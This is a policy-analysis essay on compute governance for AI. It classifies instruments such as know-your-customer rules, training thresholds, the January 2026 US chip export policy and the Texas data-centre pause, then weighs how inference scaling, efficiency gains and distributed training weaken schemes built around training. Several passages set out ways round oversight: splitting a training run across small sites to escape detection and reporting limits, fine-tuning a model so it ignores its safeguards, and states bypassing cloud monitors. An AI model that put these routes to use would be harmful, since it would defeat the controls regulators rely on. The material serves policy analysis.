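Model access also does little for scientists who need a model that nobody has built. One NAIRR team is training a system to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases from 134 million pairs of images and descriptions. A general chatbot might help the team write code or label pictures, but training the new model still takes compute. NAIRR now offers both model access and compute, since its suppliers include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic as well as supercomputing centres.

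## Instruments that fit more than one category

A single policy can belong in several categories. Public compute often comes with conditions, for example, and an export licence may require the buyer to screen its own customers. The categories that apply often differ between schemes, so the table classifies six cases under four schemes. The threshold, the export policy and the Texas pause are real, while the other three are proposals or variations on existing programmes. The table uses a scheme's published placement of an instrument where there is one, and otherwise applies the scheme's definitions.

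| Case | By action on access | By governing capacity | By Ansari's functions | By GNI's types of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC rule that lets a provider refuse service | Monitoring and restriction | Visibility, plus allocation or enforcement | Monitoring and enforcement | Hard governance |
| Compute threshold that triggers safety duties | Monitoring and restriction | Visibility; no clear place for the duties | Enforcement | Hard governance |
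| US chip export policy of January 2026 | Restriction, with some monitoring | Allocation, arguably enforcement, with some visibility | Enforcement | Hard governance |
| Location verification tied to loss of function | Monitoring and restriction | Visibility and enforcement | Monitoring and enforcement | Hard governance if a law requires it |
| Public compute on condition of safety reporting | Promotion and monitoring | Allocation and visibility | Monitoring at most | Investment |
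| Texas pause on grid connections | Restriction and monitoring | Allocation by effect, nothing by purpose | None | Hard governance |

The last column differs from the others in every row because GNI sorts measures by their form, not by their effect on compute.

### Where the schemes disagree

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is a monitoring instrument when it requires identity checks, and it is also a restriction if it gives companies the power to turn customers away. Ansari lists identity checks under monitoring and control of access under enforcement, so a law that includes both appears in two categories. When instruments are sorted by governing capacity (visibility, allocation or enforcement), the identity check provides visibility. Refusing a customer is allocation if the reason is the customer's nationality, and enforcement if the reason is a false name.

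Location verification also fits more than one category when a failed check disables the chip. Ansari puts location tracking under monitoring and "region locking", which disables a chip if its location can't be verified, under enforcement. Calling this enforcement obscures the fact that a chip can be disabled because information is missing, for example after a network fault, even if its owner has obeyed every rule. The GNI label depends on who requires the lock, because GNI's grid has no place for a chipmaker that installs one on its own initiative.

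The conflict is sharper for the compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues discuss thresholds under visibility, as part of required reporting. Ansari puts the EU AI Act's threshold under enforcement, as a form of licensing and registration. The European rule requires developers to notify the Commission, which is monitoring. It also requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, which counts as restriction because it attaches conditions to a use of compute. The duty to reduce risks has no obvious place among the capacities, because it doesn't move compute between developers and it applies to developers who have broken no rule.

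The export policy is a restriction that the government has loosened. Global Trade Alert's *BIS eases license review policy for certain advanced computing exports to China* (2026) classifies it as both an "export licensing requirement" and "liberalising". Both labels are right, since the first describes the instrument and the second the change to it. The policy is not promotion, because Chinese buyers still get less compute than they would in an open market. Among the capacities, it fits mainly under allocation because it depends on where the buyer is, though Ansari counts all export controls as enforcement.

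Public compute with a reporting condition is the easiest case for the first two schemes, which have one category for the grant of compute and another for the reports. Ansari's scheme has no category for the grant. The reports might count as monitoring, but Ansari defines monitoring as detecting what people use compute for, and a safety report may mostly describe how a finished model behaves.

### The Texas grid pause

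On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission of Texas and the operator of the state's main grid, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit data centres that wanted a connection. Approvals would stop until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. Abbott wanted to protect electricity prices, the grid, water supplies and local communities, and did not mention any risk from AI.

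The order covered all data centres, including those for cloud storage and cryptocurrency mining, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Projects outside ERCOT's region, or with their own power supply and no grid connection, could probably go ahead.

The pause still affects compute on a scale that matters for AI. ERCOT stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. Under the same allowances for servers and cooling that put Meta's cluster at about 22 megawatts, a 75-megawatt site could run about 56,000 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved, those chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

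It is harder to know how much compute the pause has held back, because developers often request connections for projects they never build. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that in September ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. ERCOT excluded 373 others, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study of large users.

The pause also served as a monitoring tool. Developers had to disclose their owners, financing, and expected power and water use, and any project that failed the audit would lose its chance of a connection. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that only 28 of 377 firms had answered the commission's questions about water and power in an earlier survey that carried no such threat. During the pause, ERCOT received answers from 93 per cent of 465 projects, according to La Nación's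 *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The surveys are not directly comparable, since one counted firms and the other projects, but the difference suggests that the pause gave developers a reason to reply. Officials now have ownership records that an AI regulator might also want.

A second Texas pause, on environmental permits for data centres, ran from 21 September to mid-November. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott has lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

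The pause on new data centres is easy to classify under monitoring, restriction and promotion, because it restricts access whatever its motive. It is harder to classify by Sastry and colleagues' capacities. The pause may slow AI progress, which they count as allocation, but they are describing ways to govern AI, and Abbott was governing a power grid. Ansari's list includes power monitoring and controls on chip factories, but nothing that withholds electricity. GNI's infrastructure row extends to energy, so the pause fits there as hard governance, even though it began as a letter from the governor.

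### Five variables

These disagreements come from five properties that every instrument has.

The first property is the act, meaning what the instrument does to access or information, such as monitoring, restriction or promotion. The trigger is what sets the act in motion, such as the buyer's location, a planned use, a failed check or a breach. The same refusal of service can be allocation or enforcement, depending on its trigger. Purpose is the reason for the act, and it determines whether the Texas pause belongs on a list of AI policies. The actor is whoever carries out the act. A location lock may work the same way whether a law requires it or a chipmaker chooses to install it, but GNI's grid includes only the legally required one. The last property is the instrument's place in the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished model's users. Ansari's scheme leaves out the Texas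 pause because the pause acts on electricity, a part of the chain that his enforcement category doesn't cover.

Legal form, which GNI's grid records, could be a sixth variable.

A single list usually draws its categories from more than one of these variables. In Ansari's scheme, monitoring is an act, verification is a standard of proof, and enforcement is defined largely by its trigger, non-compliance. An instrument has both an act and a trigger, so it can easily fit two categories, just as a data centre can be both large and American in a list sorted into "large", "American" and "state-owned".

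The three verbs avoid this fault, but each of the six cases still falls under two of them because one policy can contain several acts. Dividing the policy into its parts and then recording the five variables for each part solves this problem.

### The export policy in full

The January 2026 export policy is a good test because it includes so many conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes some of them as KYC safeguards, so the policy contains another of the six cases.

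| Part | Act | Trigger | Purpose | Actor | Place in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case licence | Restriction | Export of a qualifying chip to China or Macau | National security and support for American industry | Bureau of Industry and Security | Sale of finished chips |
| Supply certificate and cap on volume | Restriction | An application under the policy | Serving American buyers first | Exporter | Production and sale |
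| Laboratory test | Monitoring | Each shipment | Confirming the chips' performance | Independent American laboratory | Between factory and buyer |
| Customer screening | Monitoring, then restriction if the buyer refuses someone | A customer's request | Preventing misuse | Chinese buyer | Data centre |
| 25 per cent fee | Restriction, if it raises the price | The chips' arrival in the United States | Revenue, at least in part | US government | Import before re-export |

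The trigger column shows that this policy is allocation rather than enforcement in the narrow sense, because none of its five parts is triggered by a violation. Prosecuting an exporter for a false certificate would be enforcement, and it would need its own row.

Purpose remains the least certain column. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the policy, it said sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" while protecting national security. Outsiders can't observe which of these aims decided a case, so a careful record would list the stated purpose and who stated it.

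The same method resolves most of the other conflicts. The KYC rule splits into an identity check for every customer and a refusal with its own trigger. The European threshold splits into a notice and a set of safety duties, both triggered by the same number of FLOP. The conditional grant is promotion for a successful applicant and monitoring once the project starts. Cutting off funding to a project that fails to report is a restriction triggered by a breach.

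Tagging the Texas pause by both purpose and effect lets researchers classify it differently without contradicting each other. Someone studying policies against dangerous AI could exclude it because of its purpose, while someone forecasting US computing capacity in 2028 would include it because of its effect.

Policy researchers have previously classified instruments by more than one variable. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* summarises a scheme by the political scientist Christopher Hood that lists four resources of government: nodality (a central position in flows of information), authority, treasure and organisation. Hood also distinguishes "effectors", which act on the world, from "detectors", which gather information from it. Texas used its authority as an effector when it delayed connections and as a detector when it required developers to answer questions.

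Some AI policy databases already work this way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records each instrument's features in separate fields, some of which accept several answers, and links each instrument to the body that issued or administers it. Georgetown University's AGORA database has 78 tags for policy content.

### What a wrong label can cost

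Suppose a legislative committee reviews a KYC bill that its sponsors describe as a monitoring measure. It examines what data cloud companies will collect and how long they will keep it, then passes the bill. A start-up with a complicated group of foreign investors later fails the identity check and loses access to its rented chips halfway through a training run. The start-up has no right to an explanation, no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal, because the committee thought it was approving a reporting rule. If the bill had listed refusal of service as a separate restriction, someone would probably have asked how a customer could contest it.

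The Texas order could be misclassified in the same way. Its formal subject was a "verification and audit", but an analyst who filed it under reporting would miss that it stopped projects from getting power.

Labelling the export policy only as "liberalising" would also be misleading. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to re-exports, exports from abroad and transfers of the chips within China. A company in Shenzhen that bought H200s legally could not assume it would get permission to resell them to another company in the same city.

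### Whether readers would agree

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent readers put compute instruments into the same categories. The closest evidence concerns readiness ratings. Ansari asked an engineer who had not worked on the taxonomy of inference mechanisms to rate seven of its 20 mechanisms, chosen at random. The engineer's ratings matched Ansari's on five and were one step more cautious on the other two.

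Kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Seven items are too few for much confidence in these figures, since agreement on one more of them would have raised the first to 0.87. The engineer also did not check whether each mechanism belonged under monitoring, verification or enforcement.

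The engineer's hardest case was monitoring a model's written reasoning, because letting officials see the reasoning is different from establishing that they can trust it. The first is monitoring and the second is verification, and one entry on Ansari's list involves both.

Studies of other AI policies found more disagreement. In *MAIR* (2021), two trained annotators sorted policy documents into six types, such as strategies and regulations, and agreed on 77 per cent. In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), two people judged whether Australian university policies permitted particular uses of AI. They agreed on 43 of 75 cases (57 per cent) when using five categories. About two-thirds of the disagreements fell at two boundaries, one of them between a potential breach and a clear prohibition. They agreed 88 per cent of the time on the narrower question of disclosure.

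That difference gives some support to asking several narrow questions instead of one broad one, though it comes from a single study in another field. Researchers could test this directly at little cost by having two groups of policy analysts classify the same 30 compute instruments, one group using a single list and the other using the five variables, and comparing how often the members of each group agreed.

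### The case for a single list

In a checklist, overlap between categories may help, because officials who consider a know-your-customer (KYC) rule a second time may notice something they missed the first time. Three categories are also easier to present in a briefing than the 1,024 possible combinations of five variables with four values each.

Tagging takes more work and gives people more to disagree about. Someone has to decide how finely to divide a policy, and the purpose field will often be a guess. Even a large set of tags may not be useful to everyone. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) spot-checked its own classifications against AGORA's tags, but only 29 of AGORA's 78 tags corresponded to anything in its framework.

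These are good reasons to keep a short list for briefings and early discussion, but they are weaker for a statute or a database. A statute may give a person the right to appeal against a restriction but not against a reporting duty, and a researcher counting restrictions needs to know which audits can also stop a project. Nobody has to memorise the combinations, because whoever fills in a record answers only five questions about each part.

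A workable compromise is to use monitoring, restriction and promotion as headings, and to record the other four variables only for policies that fit under more than one heading. All six cases here would need those variables, but they are unusually hard to classify. A plain export ban or a grant of free computing time would need only a heading.

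## Whether schemes built around training still fit

Most compute governance instruments assume that a developer trains a powerful model in one very large run, at one site, over weeks or months. Ansari thinks this made sense when a few laboratories ran a few very long training runs and the results determined what AI could do. Legislators could ask how many operations went into training a model, and officials could look for the building where the training took place.

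Schemes built around training work only if capability comes mainly from training, if a given capability keeps needing about the same amount of compute, and if training stays in one place. All three conditions have weakened since the United States set its threshold in 2023. A training threshold no longer indicates capability if that capability comes from elsewhere, and a search for large data centres fails if developers spread out their chips. An export ban is less affected, because it withholds chips that could be used either to train models or to run them.

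### Compute spent while a model runs

A model can often give a better answer if it does more computation first. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, produce many candidate answers and keep the best, or act as an agent that uses other software and checks the results. Researchers call this inference scaling. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed that the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test rose as it used more compute on each problem. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), earlier models gained little from extra inference. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, made later models much better at using the extra compute.

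Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this compute with pre-training, the main training run. Ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Counting in powers of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference. The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Ord's figure of 10^27. By the same formula, a model just under the European threshold of 10^25 would need only about 27 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10^26.

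The formula is rough. Extra inference helps most with problems whose answers can be checked, such as programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. Many techniques also stop helping after a certain point, though OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Using that much compute on every question would be prohibitively expensive, but a criminal looking for one serious flaw in a bank's software might need to do it only once.

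Ord points out that adding inference compute to the legal threshold would create a new problem. Training compute is fixed for a given model, but inference compute depends on how each customer uses it, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. He suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would then still depend on the model rather than on how it is used, but officials would have to decide which models qualify.

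Inference scaling also shifts costs from developers to users. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the standard formulas imply that total inference compute matches training compute after 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. If each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, inference compute reaches that level after 300 million answers.

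Researchers disagree about how greater reliance on inference changes the danger from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ord expects these models to become less attractive, because users have to pay for all the inference themselves. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that malicious users may turn to them, because extra inference narrows the gap with the best private models. Both effects are plausible, but for different users. A casual user can't afford thousands of times more compute, but a well-funded group with its own chips can, and it doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards. Access to chips therefore matters more for such a group than it did when most of a model's capability came from training that the developer had already paid for.

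Developers can also use heavy inference during training. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays the board game Go. The model played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves, which made its play stronger but slower. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves chosen with search without searching itself, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the model played at about the level of a human professional without search.

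Ord thinks language models might improve in a similar way, though he is unsure that it would work. The European threshold is fairly well suited to this because it counts compute used to generate training data. Ord worries that European oversight begins only when a company deploys a model, so a developer could improve its best systems in private. Legal research that Ansari cites finds that the EU AI Act also covers systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply to inference.

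### Twenty ways to govern inference

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) examines what an authority could do about inference. It rates 20 mechanisms for readiness and tests each against 12 kinds of adversary. The adversaries combine three levels of resources, up to those of a state, with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer that runs it for users, the user, and the fine-tuner who retrains a finished model.

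| Category | Mechanism | Readiness | Adversaries it handles adequately, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counting the tokens in each request | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Monitoring | Classifying work by which parts of a mixture-of-experts model it uses | Near-term | 0 |
| Monitoring | Counting reasoning tokens and reused tokens separately | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Monitoring | Recording which region served a request | Currently deployable | 2 |
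| Monitoring | Identifying accounts and tracing their requests | Currently deployable | 2 |
| Monitoring | Measuring the energy each request uses | Speculative | 0 |
| Verification | Attestation from protected hardware of which model ran | Near-term | 2 |
| Verification | Zero-knowledge proofs (which confirm a computation without revealing the model) | Requires R&D | 0 |
| Verification | A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | 0 |
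| Verification | Digital signatures on a model's reasoning and its use of tools | Currently deployable | 5 |
| Verification | Reports of capability tests | Currently deployable as company reports; requires R&D as independent proof | 4 |
| Verification | Logs of the documents a model consulted | Currently deployable | 0 |
| Verification | Access to the model's written reasoning | Currently deployable | 2 |
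| Enforcement | Access control for each deployment | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Enforcement | Filtering outputs | Currently deployable | 2 |
| Enforcement | Limiting where inference runs | Currently deployable | 2 |
| Enforcement | Limiting how fast a customer can send requests | Currently deployable | 2 |
| Enforcement | Rules on which actions an agent may take | Currently deployable | 2 |
| Enforcement | Isolated environments for an agent's tools | Currently deployable | 2 |
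| Enforcement | Suspending a customer or model | Currently deployable | 2 |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are rated currently deployable, compared with nine of 20 in Ansari's hardware taxonomy. The main reason is that companies already count tokens for billing and limit requests to prevent abuse. The rating means only that at least one major company uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on the result.

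The results of the adversary test are less encouraging. By Ansari's counts, the mechanisms are adequate in 38 of the 154 cases where they apply, or about a quarter. Thirteen mechanisms work against a user with few resources, six against a better-resourced user, and three against a state acting as a user. None is adequate against a state that runs models for itself, because it would use its own machines and bypass cloud companies' meters and filters.

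Fine-tuners can retrain a model to ignore the safeguards its developer built in, but they can't remove a separate filter or account limit that the platform controls. Ansari rates reports of capability tests as adequate against every fine-tuner because the tests could reveal the change. The rating is generous, as Ansari partly concedes, since a fine-tuner could skip the test or submit a different model.

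Cloud platforms and model marketplaces have the most power over inference because every request they serve passes through their systems. By Ansari's assessment, platforms could use ten mechanisms as main tools of governance, a domestic regulator seven, and a group of cooperating countries five. An industry that regulates itself could use only one, access to written reasoning. Cooperating countries are best placed to use verification, because they can set up a shared body to check each other's claims.

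A law that simply required "output filtering" would be hard to apply to these platforms because each filters differently. Amazon sells filters that customers configure, Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers, OpenAI offers a free, optional checking service, and Google lets customers adjust thresholds for different kinds of harm. Platforms also add controls to other companies' models. When customers send images to Anthropic's models on Google's cloud, Google screens them for child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic's own filters also apply. The controls on a request can therefore depend on where the customer bought access, even if the model is the same.

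Monitoring inference is also more intrusive than monitoring training. A record of a training run concerns one company's project, while a log of requests may contain people's medical questions or private plans. Ansari compares the legal problem to that of communications surveillance, and it is unclear how much of this monitoring existing privacy laws allow.

None of these controls cover models that run on people's own computers. Ansari would leave these models to hardware-level governance, but Shavit, like Sastry and colleagues, favours exemptions that would exclude home computers from that as well.

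The readiness ratings are based on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ansari searched the documentation by keyword and did not read it in full, and the Amazon evidence comes from a single guide of about 4,800 pages. The search is good evidence that the products exist, but it can't show how well they work.

### When the same capability needs less compute

Developers keep reducing the training compute needed for a given capability by improving data, model designs and training methods. Ansari estimates that the compute needed falls about threefold a year on the most demanding tests. The true rate is very uncertain because developers change several things at once, so a sixfold rate is also worth trying.

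Suppose a legislator sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute seem dangerous. The table shows what the same capability would require two years later. The costs use an optimistic H100 rental price of $1.80 an hour, from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). The later costs assume that the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling about every two years.

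| | At the start | After two years at 3x a year | After two years at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute needed | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Time on Meta's 16,384 chips | About 6 months | 20 days | 5 days |
| Rental cost at the speed Meta achieved | $125 million | $7 million | $2 million |

A developer could then train an equally capable model without coming near the threshold. The compute needed would fall below even the European limit of 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster rate. To keep catching models at a fixed level of danger, a threshold would have to fall over two years by a factor of nine at the slower rate and 36 at the faster.

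New models don't always use more training compute than old ones, either. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, its predecessor at OpenAI. Greater efficiency could explain this, but so could improvements after pre-training. Officials therefore can't assume that a company's newest flagship model will have the largest training run.

Developers can also build on existing models, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ansari notes that retraining a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of its original training compute. That is far below the one-third threshold in the European rules, so a company could make many improved versions without taking on the original developer's duties.

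Lowering the threshold would cover more models that pose little danger. Even if the threshold stays fixed, the number of models above it grows as compute gets cheaper and developers buy more of it. In July 2024, only a handful of models were above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can also miss a growing number of small but capable models.

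### Training spread over many sites

Long-distance connections are too slow for chips that constantly exchange results, but newer methods let each site work alone for longer before sharing results. Ansari reports that each site's power and network use can then look like that of ordinary computing.

In published results, the start-ups that trained models across continents have so far reached only about 10 billion parameters. Even with as much training data as Llama 3.1 405B, a model of that size would have taken about 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a tenth of the European threshold. These results are evidence that the method works, but not that it can produce the most capable models. Slow connections also make training take longer or use more computing power, so a developer with access to one large data centre has little reason to spread training across sites unless it wants to avoid detection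 or can't get enough electricity in one place.

A government could still fail to recognise a large training run split among many sites. Suppose a developer divided Meta's 16,384 chips equally among 22 sites. Each site would have about 745 chips and draw about one megawatt, which might not attract attention. Each would also fall just under the limit of about 758 H100s in the American rule on remote access. That rule adds together data centres that operate as a single system, so a distributed training run could still exceed the limit, but officials would need records from every site to establish that the sites were working together.

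A chip registry still works under these conditions because it counts an owner's chips wherever they are. A training threshold also works in principle, since the number of operations doesn't depend on where they are run. Satellite images and power meters become much less useful. Tracing responsibility becomes even harder if the chips belong to hundreds of volunteers.

Inference is easier than training to split between data centres, because two data centres can process different queries without exchanging data. If more capability comes from inference, as Ord expects, governments will learn less about the most capable systems by monitoring the largest data centres.

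### Whether training compute is a good proxy for risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that legislators have never justified their choice of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. Training compute also does not reflect what developers do to make a model safe, so two models trained with the same number of operations fall into the same legal category even if only one has had safety training.

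Her evidence includes a public ranking of open models, in which the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent over two years. Small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23, for example, outperformed BLOOM with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. This evidence supports her claim about efficiency less directly than it seems to, because parameter count doesn't measure compute. By the standard formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as much data uses as much training compute as an 80-billion-parameter one.

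Hooker's examples of vague rules are more persuasive. The American order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half the total. One biological model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. It was also unclear how to count systems that combine several models.

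Hooker recommends clearer rules for counting operations, a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of each year's models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. She led a research group at Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in these rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes similar recommendations to policymakers. A percentile threshold would keep the share of regulated models steady, but that share would not depend on how many models were dangerous.

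Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk because it predicts how well a model learns its training data, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risks, and each link is imperfect. But they argue that regulators need a first filter they can apply early and cheaply. A developer knows its planned training compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Officials would then use tests and risk assessments to decide which safety measures a model needs.

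They compare this to American environmental rules, under which inspectors first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does. A crude filter does little harm if it only triggers a closer look. The EU AI Act partly follows this approach. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one based on other criteria, such as its number of users.

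In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. OpenAI announced o1 within months, and by early 2025 Ord thought that the company's deep research system might outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, although the system itself was probably below that threshold. Ord's comparison is an estimate, not a test, but it makes Heim and Koessler's prediction look too confident, at least for tasks that benefit from long reasoning.

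Their advice to count only pre-training is now outdated for the same reason. They considered later training impractical to measure and, at usually about 1 per cent of total compute, too small to matter. The European rules count later training and now seem better suited to reasoning models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also address part of Hooker's complaint about vague definitions.

Few people in this debate still consider a threshold enough by itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate risk well, and that requiring developers to register large projects has little downside. Ansari keeps thresholds as an initial screen but wants separate rules for inference. California and New York have adopted their own thresholds. Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter has held up, but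 only for duties that do little harm when the filter is wrong. Hooker's criticism applies fully to any law that would ban or permit a model based on training compute alone.

### What each category needs

**Monitoring** mostly needs new definitions. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, tokens and account holders, so officials could learn a lot about inference without new equipment. The law would have to specify which of these records matter, when separate sites count as one system, and how often officials revise a threshold. Financial regulators already make such revisions to the amounts that trigger reports of suspicious transactions. Measuring the energy each request uses would require a new instrument, but governments could manage without that measurement.

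**Verification** needs new instruments. Shavit's checks rely on saved copies of a model as it changes during training, but a finished model doesn't change as it answers questions. Inspectors could use zero-knowledge proofs instead, but these are still far too slow and expensive for the largest models. Attestation from protected hardware is closer to use. Companies already sell the hardware, and Ansari considers connecting it to their AI services the cheapest improvement available.

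**Restrictions** on chips do not need new definitions. American export controls measure a chip's performance, not what the buyer does with it, so they limit training and inference alike. Officials will still have to revise the numerical limits as a given stock of chips becomes more useful. Licences for large training runs do need new definitions, because a developer could otherwise stay below the training limit and make up the difference with inference. Limits on networking are speculative and already weak against inference, and they will look weaker still if distributed training improves.

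Promotion schemes still fit, because public programmes award chip-hours, which researchers can use to train a model or run one. Some grants may need to last longer, however. Britain's programmes allow three to 12 months, but a hospital that relies on an AI system needs compute for as long as it uses the system.

**Enforcement** against ordinary customers needs no new instruments, since platforms can already slow their requests or close their accounts. But the law needs to define what triggers these penalties when there is no single training run to stop. New definitions would achieve nothing against a state or a well-funded group with its own chips. Only controls inside the hardware could restrict those machines directly, and engineers have not yet built any that would withstand tampering by such an owner.
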